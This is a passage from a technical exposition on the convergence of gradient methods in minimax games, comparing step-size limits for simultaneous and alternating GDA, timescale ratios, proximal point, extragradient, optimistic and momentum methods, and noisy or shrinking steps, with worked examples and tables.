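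The proof is harder than for simultaneous GDA because the update Jacobian is a product of the Jacobians of two half-steps, and the spectral radius of a product can exceed the product of the spectral radii. The multipliers are also no longer 1 − ηλ, so the eigenvalues of M alone do not determine them. Which player goes first does not affect local stability, because PQ and QP have the same eigenvalues for square matrices P and Q.

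These rates hold near the equilibrium, or everywhere if the payoff is quadratic. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove rates from any starting point for all strongly convex-concave games with bounded second derivatives. They use one condition number for each player, κₓ and κᵧ, and a third for the interaction, κₓᵧ, which is the strongest interaction divided by the geometric mean of the players' smallest curvatures. Up to constants and a logarithm of the accuracy, the number of updates is

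- κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ² for simultaneous GDA
- at most κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ) for alternating GDA

The first expression is exact in the worst case, because there is a game on which no constant step sizes do better. So alternating GDA is faster in the worst case whenever κₓᵧ is large compared with √κₓ + √κᵧ. Otherwise, both methods behave much like ordinary gradient descent.

If all three condition numbers equal κ, the bound for alternating GDA is of order κ^1.5, which is worse than the local rate of κ. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the rate is worse than κ for some non-quadratic game. Their computer search for worst cases gave an estimate of about κ^1.4, which may be too high.

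Their experiments on random quadratic games with 100 numbers per player fit the formulas. With a smallest curvature of 0.01 and a largest curvature and strongest interaction of 1, simultaneous GDA needed about 104,000 gradient computations and alternating GDA about 570. Doubling the strongest interaction raised the counts to about 417,000 and 780. The fourfold increase for simultaneous GDA matches the κₓᵧ² term.

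The second player can also respond to a point beyond the first player's new position. On f = xy, suppose the second player uses x − γηy in place of x′. Setting γ = 0 gives simultaneous GDA, and γ = 1 gives alternating GDA. The determinant of the update is 1 + (1 − γ)η². With γ above 1, the determinant is below 1, and the iterates converge for η below 2/√(2γ − 1). Lee and colleagues' Alex-GDA builds on this idea and lets both players respond to such extrapolated points. It needs on the order of κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ updates and computes each player's gradient once per update, half as often as extragradient. Gidel and colleagues had earlier made alternating GDA converge on bilinear games by adding negative momentum.

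### Why a faster second player changes what is stable

If the first player uses step size η and the second uses τη, where τ is the timescale ratio, the flow becomes dx/dt = −∇ₓf, dy/dt = τ∇ᵧf. Its Jacobian M_τ is M with the second player's rows multiplied by τ. This changes the eigenvalues but not the fixed points.

The reason to do this is the order of play in the game itself. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that GANs and adversarial training are sequential games. The first player commits to a generator or a classifier, and the second then picks the best discriminator or attack against it. The first player should therefore minimise φ(x) = max_y f(x, y), which already includes the second player's response. A Nash equilibrium does not account for this response and may not exist. For f = sin(x + y), every fixed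 point puts one player at a minimum of its loss and the other at a maximum, so there is not even a local Nash equilibrium.

A strict local minmax point is a fixed point where two matrices are positive definite:

−∇²ᵧᵧf and ∇²ₓₓf − ∇²ₓᵧf (∇²ᵧᵧf)⁻¹ ∇²ᵧₓf.

The condition on −∇²ᵧᵧf means that y is at a strict local maximum of f for the given x. The longer expression, the Schur complement, is the curvature of φ when y follows its best local response. Every differential Nash equilibrium is a strict local minmax point, but the converse is false. Jin and colleagues give the example f = −x² + 5xy − y². If y stays at 0, x = 0 is a maximum of f. If y instead plays its best response, y = 2.5x, then φ(x) = 5.25x², so x = 0 is the right choice for a player who expects a response. The attracting point of Daskalakis and Panageas, where the first player seemed to do badly, is also a strict local minmax point,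 with φ(x) = 0.055x².

Jin and colleagues showed that as τ goes to infinity, the stable fixed points of GDA are exactly the strict local minmax points, apart from degenerate cases. Fiez and Ratliff explain this through the eigenvalues of M_τ, using an argument control theorists have long applied to systems with a fast and a slow part. As τ grows, one group of eigenvalues approaches those of the Schur complement, while the others grow roughly as τ times the eigenvalues of −∇²ᵧᵧf. Stability requires both groups to have positive real part, and these are the two conditions that define a strict local minmax point.

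Their main theorem concerns finite ratios τ, since a program can't use an infinite one. When ∇²ᵧᵧf and the Schur complement are invertible, a fixed point is stable for the flow at every τ above some finite τ\* if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. At a differential Nash equilibrium τ\* is zero, so the equilibrium is stable at every ratio. They also prove that a fixed point that is stable at τ = 1 but is not a strict local minmax point becomes unstable once τ is large enough.

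A complex pair of eigenvalues sums to zero when it reaches the imaginary axis, so τ\* can be found from a polynomial in τ that vanishes whenever two eigenvalues sum to zero. Its largest positive root is τ\*, and if it has no positive root, τ\* is zero. If the players have n₁ and n₂ parameters respectively, this amounts to finding an eigenvalue of a matrix with n₁n₂ rows, whose entries come from the second derivatives at the equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees that such a ratio exists, but computing it requires already knowing the equilibrium.

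Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, find that gradient methods often fail to converge to local minmax points when ∇²ᵧᵧf is not invertible. For example, on f = xy, where ∇²ᵧᵧf is zero, no τ makes the flow converge.

### A larger ratio can repair the flow and tighten the step

The origin is a strict local minmax point of f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, since the best response y = 2x gives φ(x) = (3/2)x². It is not a Nash equilibrium because, with y fixed at 0, x = 0 maximizes f, which the x player wants to minimize. The scaled Jacobian M_τ has rows (−1, 2) and (−2τ, τ), with trace τ − 1 and determinant 3τ, so the flow is stable exactly when τ > 1. At τ = 1 the flow circles the origin, and simultaneous GDA spirals outward at every step size.

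For τ above 1, the eigenvalues of M_τ determine the limit on η for simultaneous GDA by the same rule as before. Up to τ = 7 + 4√3 ≈ 13.9, the eigenvalues are complex or equal, and the limit is the trace divided by the determinant, (τ − 1)/(3τ), which rises with τ. Above that value, the eigenvalues are real and the limit is 2 divided by the larger eigenvalue. That eigenvalue grows almost in proportion to τ, so the limit falls as τ increases.

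| τ | Eigenvalues of M_τ | Limit on η | The second player's step at that limit | Updates for a tenfold approach at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.73i | none allowed | – | never |
| 2 | 0.5 ± 2.40i | 0.167 | 0.33 | 108 |
| 5 | 2 ± 3.32i | 0.267 | 1.33 | 15 |
| 13.9 | 6.46, twice | 0.309 | 4.31 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 and 15 | 0.133 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.13 and 95.9 | 0.021 | 2.09 | 35 |

Raising τ from 1 to 2 makes the flow converge, and raising it further to 13.9 nearly doubles the largest step η at which the discrete updates converge. By τ = 100 this limit has fallen to about 0.02, although the flow is just as stable. The second player's own curvature of 1 limits its step, τη, to about 2, so the first player's step η is limited to about 2/τ. The slow eigenvalue stays near 3, so once this limit applies, the number of updates needed to converge grows in proportion to τ.

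Taking several small ascent steps for each descent step avoids this limit. Jin and colleagues describe GDA in this form. In the example, after 100 ascent steps of size η = 0.3, the second player is almost at its best response, y = 2x. The next descent step then multiplies x by 1 − 3η = 0.1. The limit on η is about 2/3, thirty times the limit at τ = 100, but each update requires 100 ascent gradients.

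Unequal speeds can also help at a Nash equilibrium if the players' curvatures differ. On f = ½x² + 0.1xy − 0.005y², the second player's curvature is a hundredth of the first's. With equal steps and the best η, simultaneous GDA needs about 56 updates to get ten times closer to the equilibrium. It needs 7 if the second player's step is 100 times the first's (τ = 100), because each player's step is then inversely proportional to its curvature. Lee and colleagues choose the steps this way for their bound on simultaneous GDA.

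### Turns and speeds together

Alternating updates can converge to this kind of point even when simultaneous updates can't. On f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 with equal steps, simultaneous GDA doesn't converge for any step size. The alternating update has determinant (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², and its iterates converge for every η below 0.894. With τ = 100, however, alternating GDA converges only for η below 0.019, slightly less than the simultaneous limit of 0.021. Alternation removes the outward push of the rotation, but it doesn't help when the second player's own curvature limits the step.

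Alternation is also less selective than a large τ. In the mirror image of this game, f = x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, the origin is not a minmax point, because the second player is at a minimum of the payoff it wants to maximise. With equal steps the determinant is again 1 − η², and alternating GDA also converges to the origin here. At τ = 1.05 the flow moves away from the origin, but alternating GDA with η = 0.1 still converges to it, and moves away only when τ exceeds 1/(1 − η), or about 1.11. Simultaneous GDA cannot converge to a point that the flow moves away from, as the comparison of the two stability tests showed.

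## How do extragradient, proximal, optimistic and momentum methods change the limit on the step?

Alternating updates remove the outward push of a finite step, but on f = xy they only keep the players on a closed curve. Other methods add an inward pull, either by evaluating the gradient away from the current position or by reusing the previous move. Their step limits are calculated much as for GDA. For each eigenvalue λ = p + iq of the game Jacobian M, the method gives an equation for the multiplier μ in terms of ηλ, and every solution must have absolute value below 1.

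### The proximal point method

The proximal point update,

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ₊₁),

has the new position on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation. Numerical analysts call it implicit Euler. Along an eigenvector, uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − ηλuₖ₊₁, so

μ = 1/(1 + ηλ), with |1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2ηp + η²|λ|².

The term η²|λ|² increases |μ|² in GDA, but in the proximal method it is in the denominator and reduces |μ|². For an imaginary eigenvalue iσ, |μ|² = 1/(1 + η²σ²), which is below 1 for every step size. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) proves that the method converges on every bilinear game with an invertible matrix. Whenever the flow is stable, the method is stable at every step size. Farzin and colleagues note that this is a standard property of implicit Euler, which numerical analysts call A-stability.

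The proximal point method also converges faster with larger steps. On f = xy with η = 10, a single update brings the players about ten times closer to the origin. However, each update requires solving F(zₖ₊₁) = (zₖ − zₖ₊₁)/η for zₖ₊₁. As η grows, this equation approaches F(zₖ₊₁) = 0, so taking one very large step amounts to solving the game outright. Zhang and Yu remark that the method is rarely used in practice because it is implicit.

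### Implicit steps can attract to the wrong point

The inward pull occurs at bad fixed points as well as good ones. If p is negative, the flow moves away from the fixed point, but |μ| still falls below 1 once η exceeds 2|p|/|λ|².

In the second running example with a = −0.1 and b = 1, f = −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y² and λ = −0.1 ± i. Each player is at a maximum of its own loss at the origin, so the origin is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a local minmax point. Under the flow, the distance from the origin grows like e^(0.1t). Yet the proximal point method converges to the origin for every η above 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. At η = 0.5, each update multiplies the distance from the origin by about 0.93, while the flow would increase it by about 5% in the same time.

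The threshold 0.198 is also the largest step for GDA when the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± i, because changing the sign of λ turns one condition into the other. The proximal point method can therefore converge to a point that repels the flow, and when started nearby it always converges to a point that attracts the flow exponentially. GDA can fail to converge to an exponentially attracting point, but it is never stable at a point that repels the flow.

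One might suspect that the implicit equation picks out a meaningless solution here. It doesn't, for moderate steps. Solving it amounts to finding an equilibrium (x′, y′) of an auxiliary game with payoff

f(x′, y′) + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2η) − ‖y′ − y‖²/(2η),

in which each player pays a penalty for moving far from its current position. The penalties add curvature 1/η, which outweighs the −0.1 for η below 10, so the auxiliary game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Players who solve each auxiliary game perfectly still end up at the origin of the original game.

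Farzin and colleagues prove that, for η below 1/L, where L again bounds how fast the gradient can change, the set of starting points from which the proximal point method converges to one of its unstable fixed points has zero volume. "Unstable" here means unstable under the proximal point method, not under the flow. In the example 1/L is about 0.995, so the theorem does not exclude convergence to the origin for steps between 0.198 and 0.995.

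Damped Newton, another method in their paper, is an extreme case. Its update is zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η(∇F)⁻¹F, so its multiplier is 1 − η for every λ. When η is below 2, it converges locally to every fixed point where M is invertible, including those that both players would want to leave.

### Extragradient

Extragradient avoids the implicit equation by taking a trial step first:

ẑ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ), zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(ẑ).

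The trial step multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηλ, so the full update has

μ = 1 − ηλ(1 − ηλ) = 1 − ηλ + η²λ².

For λ = iσ this gives |μ|² = 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴, which is below 1 exactly when ησ < 1. The best step is η = 1/(σ√2), which gives |μ| = 0.866.

For a real positive eigenvalue the condition is also ηλ < 1, which is half the limit for GDA. At ηλ = 1 the trial step lands on the fixed point, where the gradient is zero, so the actual step has zero length. Above that, the trial step overshoots the fixed point and the gradient there has the opposite sign, so the actual step moves away from the fixed point.

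Extragradient also approximately solves the proximal point equation. The solution starts with zₖ as a guess for zₖ₊₁ and repeatedly substitutes the guess into the right-hand side. One substitution gives GDA, two give extragradient, and each further one adds the next term of the series 1 − ηλ + η²λ² − η³λ³ + …, whose sum is 1/(1 + ηλ). The series converges only when η|λ| is below 1, so extra substitutions do not allow steps as large as the proximal point method does. On an imaginary eigenvalue, three substitutions raise the limit on ησ to 1.27, but four bring it back to 1. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* similarly proves that no method that starts from the last iterate and uses a fixed number of nested gradients is faster than extragradient by more than a constant factor.

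That constant can still be worth having. Zhang and Yu let the trial step have its own size γ and call the real step α, which changes the multiplier to 1 − αλ + αγλ². On a bilinear game,

|μ|² = (1 − αγσ²)² + α²σ².

Shrinking α while keeping αγ fixed removes the last term, which is the outward push of the rotation. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the game matrix. For large κ, Zhang and Yu obtain a multiplier of about 1 − 2/κ² in the limit where the real step α goes to zero and the trial step γ goes to infinity. The best multiplier with equal steps is about 1 − 1/(2κ²), so the unequal steps need about a quarter as many updates.

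The improvement depends on the game being bilinear. A real positive eigenvalue requires γλ < 1, so a trial step of γ = 2 fails in any uncoupled direction with curvature above 0.5. Lu's Jacobian method, which keeps only the inward term, has the same weakness.

### Optimistic GDA

Optimistic GDA needs only one new gradient per update, because it predicts the next gradient from the last two:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − 2ηF(zₖ) + ηF(zₖ₋₁).

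If the gradient changes by about the same amount as last time, 2F(zₖ) − F(zₖ₋₁) is close to F(zₖ₊₁), the gradient that the proximal point method would use. Each update depends on two earlier positions, so every eigenvalue of M gives two multipliers. Substituting uₖ = μᵏ leads to the equation

μ² − (1 − 2ηλ)μ − ηλ = 0,

with solutions μ = ½ − ηλ ± ½√(1 + 4η²λ²).

On an imaginary eigenvalue the expression under the root is 1 − 4η²σ². While ησ is below ½, the root is real and the larger multiplier satisfies

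|μ|² = ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²σ²)),

which falls from 1 to ½ as the step grows. Beyond ησ = ½ the root is imaginary and adds to the rotation instead. The larger multiplier grows quickly and reaches absolute value 1 at ησ = 1/√3, or about 0.577. Zhang and Yu's exact conditions for bilinear games give the same limit. (Their α is 2η in this notation and their β is η.) The best step for a single σ is therefore only 13% below the point of divergence, whereas for GDA with one complex pair it is half the limit.

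On f = xy, where there is only one singular value, optimistic GDA at its best step size needs 7 gradient evaluations to get ten times closer to the origin, and extragradient needs 32. The order reverses when there are several singular values and the largest is ten times the smallest. Each method must then use one step size for all singular values, and at its best step size optimistic GDA needs about 1,380 evaluations and extragradient about 940. The smallest singular value now limits the speed of convergence, and extragradient's larger permitted step more than makes up for its second gradient evaluation per update.

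### The limits side by side

The table gives the largest stable η for different eigenvalues. The last column evaluates every method on f = xy with η = 0.5.

| Method | λ = iσ | Real λ > 0 | 0.1 ± i | 1 ± 2i | Largest \|μ\| on f = xy, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | none | 2/λ | 0.198 | 0.400 | 1.118 |
| Proximal point | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.894 |
| Extragradient | 1/σ | 1/λ | 1.162 | 0.651 | 0.901 |
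| Optimistic GDA | 0.577/σ | 0.667/λ | 0.600 | 0.288 | 0.707 |

When rotation dominates, as with eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, both explicit look-ahead methods allow much larger steps than GDA. With more curvature, this advantage can disappear. For 1 ± 2i, optimistic GDA diverges at η = 0.3, while plain GDA still converges. Alternating GDA has a step limit of 1.82 for 0.1 ± i and 0.667 for 1 ± 2i. Both limits are higher than those of either explicit look-ahead method, but alternating GDA doesn't converge on f = xy.

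Like the proximal point method, extragradient and optimistic GDA can converge to bad points where the flow is unstable, because all three methods have the same first correction in their modified flows. In the example with λ = −0.1 ± i, extragradient converges to the origin for η between 0.230 and 0.734, and optimistic GDA for η between 0.208 and 0.524. These two methods can therefore be stable where the flow is unstable, as well as the reverse.

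### Which fixed points attract optimistic GDA?

Daskalakis and Panageas show that every fixed point that is linearly stable for GDA is also linearly stable for optimistic GDA if η is below 1/(2L), and that some points are stable only for optimistic GDA. They also show that optimistic GDA, like GDA, converges to its unstable fixed points only from a set of starting points with zero volume, provided the matrix of second derivatives of f is invertible everywhere.

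The origin of f = xy is one of the additional stable points, and its stability is desirable because it is the game's equilibrium. The same paper also gives the example f = ½x² + ½y² + 4xy, whose eigenvalues at the origin are ±3.87i. GDA therefore spirals away from the origin at every step size, while optimistic GDA converges to it for η below about 0.149. This convergence is undesirable because, with x fixed at 0, the second player is at a minimum of the payoff it wants to maximise.

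Both examples have purely imaginary eigenvalues. As η goes to zero, the sign of p determines stability for both methods whenever p is nonzero, so the extra points must have p = 0, where linearization does not determine the flow's stability. This classification does not cover the spurious attraction at −0.1 ± i, which disappears for small steps but does occur at steps below 1/(2L).

Daskalakis and Panageas also planted a local Nash equilibrium in a random polynomial game where each player chooses five numbers. Of 10,000 random starts, 87% reached it under optimistic GDA and 79.3% under GDA. All eigenvalues at the planted point equal 2, so both methods are locally stable there for small steps. The difference is in the size of the basin of attraction, and one random game is weak evidence that optimism generally enlarges it.

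### Momentum with simultaneous updates

Heavy-ball momentum adds a multiple β of the previous move to each update:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ) + β(zₖ − zₖ₋₁).

In minimisation β is usually positive, so that moves in a consistent direction build up. A negative β partly cancels the previous move. The multipliers satisfy

μ² − (1 + β − ηλ)μ + β = 0.

Their product is β, so convergence requires |β| < 1. To find the edge of the stable region, set μ = e^(iφ) and solve for ηλ:

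ηλ = (1 + β)(1 − cos φ) − i(1 − β) sin φ.

As φ varies, this traces an ellipse with centre 1 + β, horizontal half-width 1 + β and vertical half-height 1 − β. The fixed point attracts when ηλ lies inside the ellipse for every eigenvalue λ. When β = 0, the ellipse is the circle for GDA. Positive momentum makes the ellipse wider and flatter, and negative momentum makes it taller and narrower.

Each of these ellipses touches the imaginary axis at the origin and otherwise lies to the right of it, so no imaginary eigenvalue can be inside. Simultaneous momentum therefore diverges on bilinear games for every η and β. Gidel and colleagues proved this for β ≥ −1/16 and found it numerically for smaller β. Zhang and Yu later proved that no setting converges, even if the two players use different momentum parameters.

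Optimistic GDA does converge on these games with simultaneous updates, although Daskalakis and Panageas describe it as having negative momentum. It corrects each step by subtracting a difference of gradients, while momentum uses a difference of positions, and on f = xy these two differences are at right angles.

### Why smaller momentum allows larger steps

Most games are not exactly bilinear, and with some curvature simultaneous momentum can converge. Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, derive a step limit from a modified flow. They assume that |q| exceeds |p| for every eigenvalue, and that the flow is stable under Wang and Chizat's condition on partial curvature. Their modified flow then converges locally if, for every eigenvalue,

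η < [2(1 − β)²/(1 + β)] · p/(q² − p²).

The first factor increases as β decreases, so smaller momentum (meaning more negative, not closer to zero) permits larger steps.

The reason is visible in the real part of the modified flow's eigenvalue, where a positive value means attraction:

p/(1 − β) − η(1 + β)(q² − p²)/(2(1 − β)³).

Repeated moves in one direction add up to a step of η/(1 − β), so momentum scales the pull p by 1/(1 − β). It scales the outward push by (1 + β)/(1 − β)³, which changes much faster with β. With β = 0.9, a common choice in minimisation, the pull becomes 10 times as strong and the push 1,900 times as strong, so the step limit falls by a factor of 190.

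Since the bound comes from a modified flow, it is approximate. The ellipse gives the exact limit for the discrete updates:

η < [2(1 − β)²/(1 + β)] · p/(q² + r²p²), where r = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

The two formulas differ only in the p² term, which is negligible when q is much larger than rp, but r grows without bound as β approaches −1. The table compares them for λ = 0.1 ± i and also gives the exact limit for a real eigenvalue of 1, as in minimisation.

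| β | Bound from the modified flow, 0.1 ± i | Exact limit, 0.1 ± i | Exact limit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00106 | 0.00105 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0337 | 0.0333 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.909 | 0.826 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 7.29 | 1.57 | 0.2 |

The approximation is good down to about β = −0.5 but fails below that. The exact limit peaks at about 1.83, near β = −0.83, then shrinks as β approaches −1 because the ellipse becomes too narrow for even a small real part. So in this example, smaller momentum widens the range over most of the interval, but not all the way to −1.

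In minimisation the eigenvalues are real, so only the ellipse's width matters and the limit is 2(1 + β)/λ. Larger momentum therefore permits larger steps, the opposite of the rule for strongly interacting players. A game with both real and complex eigenvalues has to satisfy both limits. If the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± i and 1, changing β from −0.5 to −0.9 lowers the common limit from 0.826 to 0.2.

### When positive momentum is faster

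A wide range of permitted steps does not imply fast convergence at a given step. Feng and colleagues prove that the β that makes their modified flow converge fastest locally is positive when η is at most p/(2(q² − p²)) for every eigenvalue, which is a quarter of their step limit at β = 0. As β rises from zero, the pull term in the real part grows at rate p and the push term at rate 2η(q² − p²), so the pull grows faster when η is below this threshold.

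For eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, the threshold is about 0.05. At η = 0.02, the discrete method needs about 1,100 updates to get ten times closer to the fixed point with β = 0.3, 1,280 without momentum and 1,770 with β = −0.5. Positive momentum helps here mostly by making up for a step that is too small. If η can also be chosen, negative momentum is faster than no momentum. The method then needs about 150 updates with β = −0.5 and η = 0.45, compared with about 460 at the best step without momentum.

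### Negative momentum with alternating updates

On bilinear games, momentum works only if the players also take turns, as in the method of Gidel and colleagues, where each player adds β times its own previous move to the alternating GDA update. With the same β for both, the multipliers on f = xy solve

(μ − 1)²(μ − β)² + η²μ³ = 0.

Zhang and Yu's exact conditions for this equation reduce to −1 < β < 0 and η < 2(1 + β). For a general bilinear game, the limit on η becomes 2(1 + β)/σ, where σ is the largest singular value. More negative momentum therefore narrows the range of steps in this case, contrary to the rule for simultaneous updates. If the players use different momentum parameters, at least one parameter must be negative.

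The modified flow of Feng and colleagues explains why the sign of β matters. On f = xy, momentum produces an outward push of η(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)³), and alternation subtracts η/(2(1 − β)²) from it. What remains is an inward pull of

−βη/(1 − β)³,

which is positive exactly when β is negative. At β = 0 the two effects cancel, leaving the closed curves of alternating GDA. The pull is largest at β = −½. With that value and η = 0.5, the formula predicts that each update multiplies distances by 0.964, and the exact figure is 0.963. Optimistic GDA manages 0.707 at the same step, also with one gradient per player, so negative momentum is stable here but slow.

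These results are for linear updates and leave open what happens from distant starts on other payoffs. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, closed much of that gap. They prove that alternating updates with β = −½ and η = 1/(5L) work from any starting point in every smooth convex-concave game that has a saddle point. After T updates, the average of ‖F‖² over the path is at most

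12‖z₀ − z\*‖²/(η²T).

The proof uses a quadratic Lyapunov function of the players' positions, gradients and latest moves, which decreases over each full round. The step is deliberately conservative, and the paper does not optimise the constants. On a bilinear game with β = −½, the exact limit is 1/L, which is five times this step.

If each player's loss also has curvature of at least m > 0 in that player's own parameters, the squared distance to the equilibrium is at most 6(1 − ηm)ᵀ times its starting value. The number of updates needed is then proportional to the condition number L/m, which is the best possible order for any method that uses only gradients. Extragradient and optimistic GDA achieve the same order. Simultaneous updates with negative momentum need more, because an earlier lower bound on their number of updates grows as (L/m)^1.5.

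## Do shrinking, noisy or sign-changing steps alter the verdict?

The step limits so far assume that the players use a constant step size and exact gradients. In practice, many training programs lower the step size as training goes on, and most estimate each gradient from a random sample of the data, which adds noise. Below, ηₖ denotes the step size at update k.

### Shrinking steps on f = xy

On f = xy, simultaneous GDA multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + ηₖ²) at update k. The product of these factors stays finite exactly when the sum of the ηₖ² is finite. With ηₖ = 1/k, the product of the squared factors tends to sinh(π)/π ≈ 3.68, so the distance settles at about 1.92 times its starting value. The first update contributes a factor of 1.41. The players keep turning, because update k turns them by about 1/k radians and these angles sum to infinity. In the long run they circle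 at a fixed distance, as they do under the gradient flow, but each further turn multiplies the total number of updates by about 535.

Steps can also shrink too slowly. With ηₖ = 1/√k, the squared distance after n updates is exactly n + 1 times its starting value.

| Step at update k | Sum of steps | Sum of squares | Distance under GDA | Distance under extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | grows geometrically | shrinks geometrically |
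| 1/√k | infinite | infinite | grows like √k | shrinks like 1/√k |
| 1/k | infinite | 1.64 | settles at 1.92 times the start | settles at 0.74 times the start |
| 1/k² | 1.64 | 1.08 | settles at 1.47 times the start | settles at 0.96 times the start |

Extragradient multiplies the squared distance by 1 − ηₖ² + ηₖ⁴, which is never below 3/4, so a finite sum of squared step sizes limits its total contraction in the same way. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) describes noiseless GDA as settling on a circle that depends on the starting point, and noiseless extragradient as spiralling in to the origin. Extragradient does spiral in to the origin with constant steps below 1 and with steps like 1/√k. But the paper's theorems require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, and under that condition extragradient also ends up on a circle.

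### When the updates follow the flow

The theory of shrinking steps is older than learning in games. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted the level at which an experiment gives a chosen average response, when each trial returns only a noisy result. They gave a way to choose successive levels that approach the right one. Benaïm (1999), in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, set out the general theory that later work on games relies on. The usual conditions, which Mazumdar and colleagues also adopt for games, are

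- the sum of the ηₖ is infinite
- the sum of the ηₖ² is finite
- the noise has mean zero given the past, and bounded variance
- the iterates stay bounded.

The first condition gives the players unlimited flow time. Without it, they stop wherever they happen to be, as with the 1/k² steps in the table, where they turn through only about 82 degrees. The second condition controls the noise. A gradient estimate with variance s² adds variance ηₖ²s² to the position, and the second condition ensures that the total variance from later steps shrinks to zero as k grows.

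To compare the updates with the flow, we place the nth iterate at time η₁ + … + ηₙ and join the iterates with straight lines. We then start the flow from a point on this path and measure the largest gap between the two over the next T units of time. The path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the flow if, for every fixed T, this gap goes to zero as the starting point moves later. Euler's error over such a window falls as the steps shrink, but stays about the same size in every window if the step is constant.

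The condition on squares can be relaxed if large noise is rare enough. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (2022) shows that if the noise has bounded moments up to order q, steps 1/k^ℓ with ℓ > 2/(2 + q) are enough for the updates to follow the flow in this sense. The condition is ℓ > 1/2 for finite variance (q = 2) and ℓ > 1/6 for q = 10. The result assumes bounded gradients, which f = xy does not have.

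The players can drift away even when their updates follow the flow over every window. Take f = xy without noise and let ηₖ = 0.5/√k. The gap between the updates and the flow over any fixed window goes to zero, but the distance from the origin grows like k^(1/8), doubling each time the number of updates rises 256-fold. Theorems about the long run therefore also require bounded iterates. Hsieh and colleagues prove boundedness when the squared step sizes have a finite sum and, far from the origin, the flow never points outwards.

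Under these conditions, they prove that the iterates converge with probability 1 to an internally chain-transitive set of the flow. In such a set, a chain of flow paths with arbitrarily small jumps between them can link any two points (*An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, 2011). In minimisation these sets contain only critical points, but in games they can also be cycles, including attracting cycles that contain no equilibrium.

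For f = xy, the theorem rules out almost nothing. A path that follows a circle and jumps repeatedly to slightly larger or smaller ones can reach any point of a disc, so every point of the plane belongs to a chain-transitive set. The theorem therefore allows the circle at 1.92, the circle at 0.74 and the origin.

Away from this borderline, the flow's stability near the fixed point determines whether the discrete methods can converge to it. If every eigenvalue of M has positive real part, Hsieh and colleagues show that GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and their alternating versions all converge to the fixed point with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided the players start close enough and the steps are small enough. If the flow moves away from the fixed point in some direction, and the noise is bounded and pushes in every direction, these methods converge to it with probability zero.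 Mazumdar and colleagues prove the same zero-probability result for simultaneous gradient play at strict saddles, where some eigenvalues have negative real part and the others positive.

Shrinking steps remove the false attraction of look-ahead methods at eigenvalues such as −0.1 ± i. That attraction occurs only when steps exceed a certain size. Shrinking steps eventually fall below that size, and the point then repels.

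### The price of shrinking

Convergence can still be slow with shrinking steps. With ηₖ = 1/k, an eigenvalue with real part p eventually makes the distance to the equilibrium shrink like 1/k^p instead of geometrically. For eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, getting ten times closer then requires 10¹⁰ times as many total updates, while the best constant step gets ten times closer with about 460 more updates.

A larger schedule such as 10/k improves the eventual rate to 1/k, but its first fifty steps all exceed this game's limit of 0.198. GDA first carries the players to about 61,000 times their starting distance. The distance then falls roughly as 8.4 million divided by k, so the players need more than eight million updates to return to that starting distance, even though the schedule meets both conditions on the steps. In a nonlinear game, the initial growth might carry the players out of the basin of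 attraction.

### Noise with a constant step

With a constant step the noise never fades, so the players can at best hover around an equilibrium. The second running example, with eigenvalues a ± ib, shows how widely. Each update multiplies the mean squared distance by |1 − ηλ|² and adds η²s², where s² is the total variance of the gradient noise. The two effects balance at a mean squared distance of

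ηs²/(2a − η(a² + b²)).

The denominator reaches zero at η = 2a/(a² + b²), which is GDA's step limit without noise. A differential equation whose noise adds the same variance per unit of time gives ηs²/(2a) instead. It leaves out the outward push of the finite step, so it predicts a finite spread at every η. The table gives the root-mean-square distance for a = 0.1, b = 1 and s = 1.

| η | GDA | Noisy differential equation |
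|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.19 | 4.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | diverges | 1.12 |

A step of 0.19 is still below the limit of 0.198, but with noisy gradients the players fluctuate five times as far from equilibrium as the differential equation predicts. A step well below the limit is therefore better when gradients are noisy.

*Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares noisy learning in continuous and discrete time for a family of rules that includes gradient steps. It distinguishes two kinds of game by the product (z − z′)·(F(z) − F(z′)), which is always zero in null-monotone games, such as bilinear ones, and at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some μ > 0 in strongly monotone games. The running example is strongly monotone with μ = a.

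| Game | Continuous time | Discrete time, constant step |
|---|---|---|
| Null-monotone | The mean distance grows without bound. Moving slightly further out takes finite time on average, moving closer takes infinite time. | The mean distance grows without bound if the choices are unbounded. The timing is a conjecture. |
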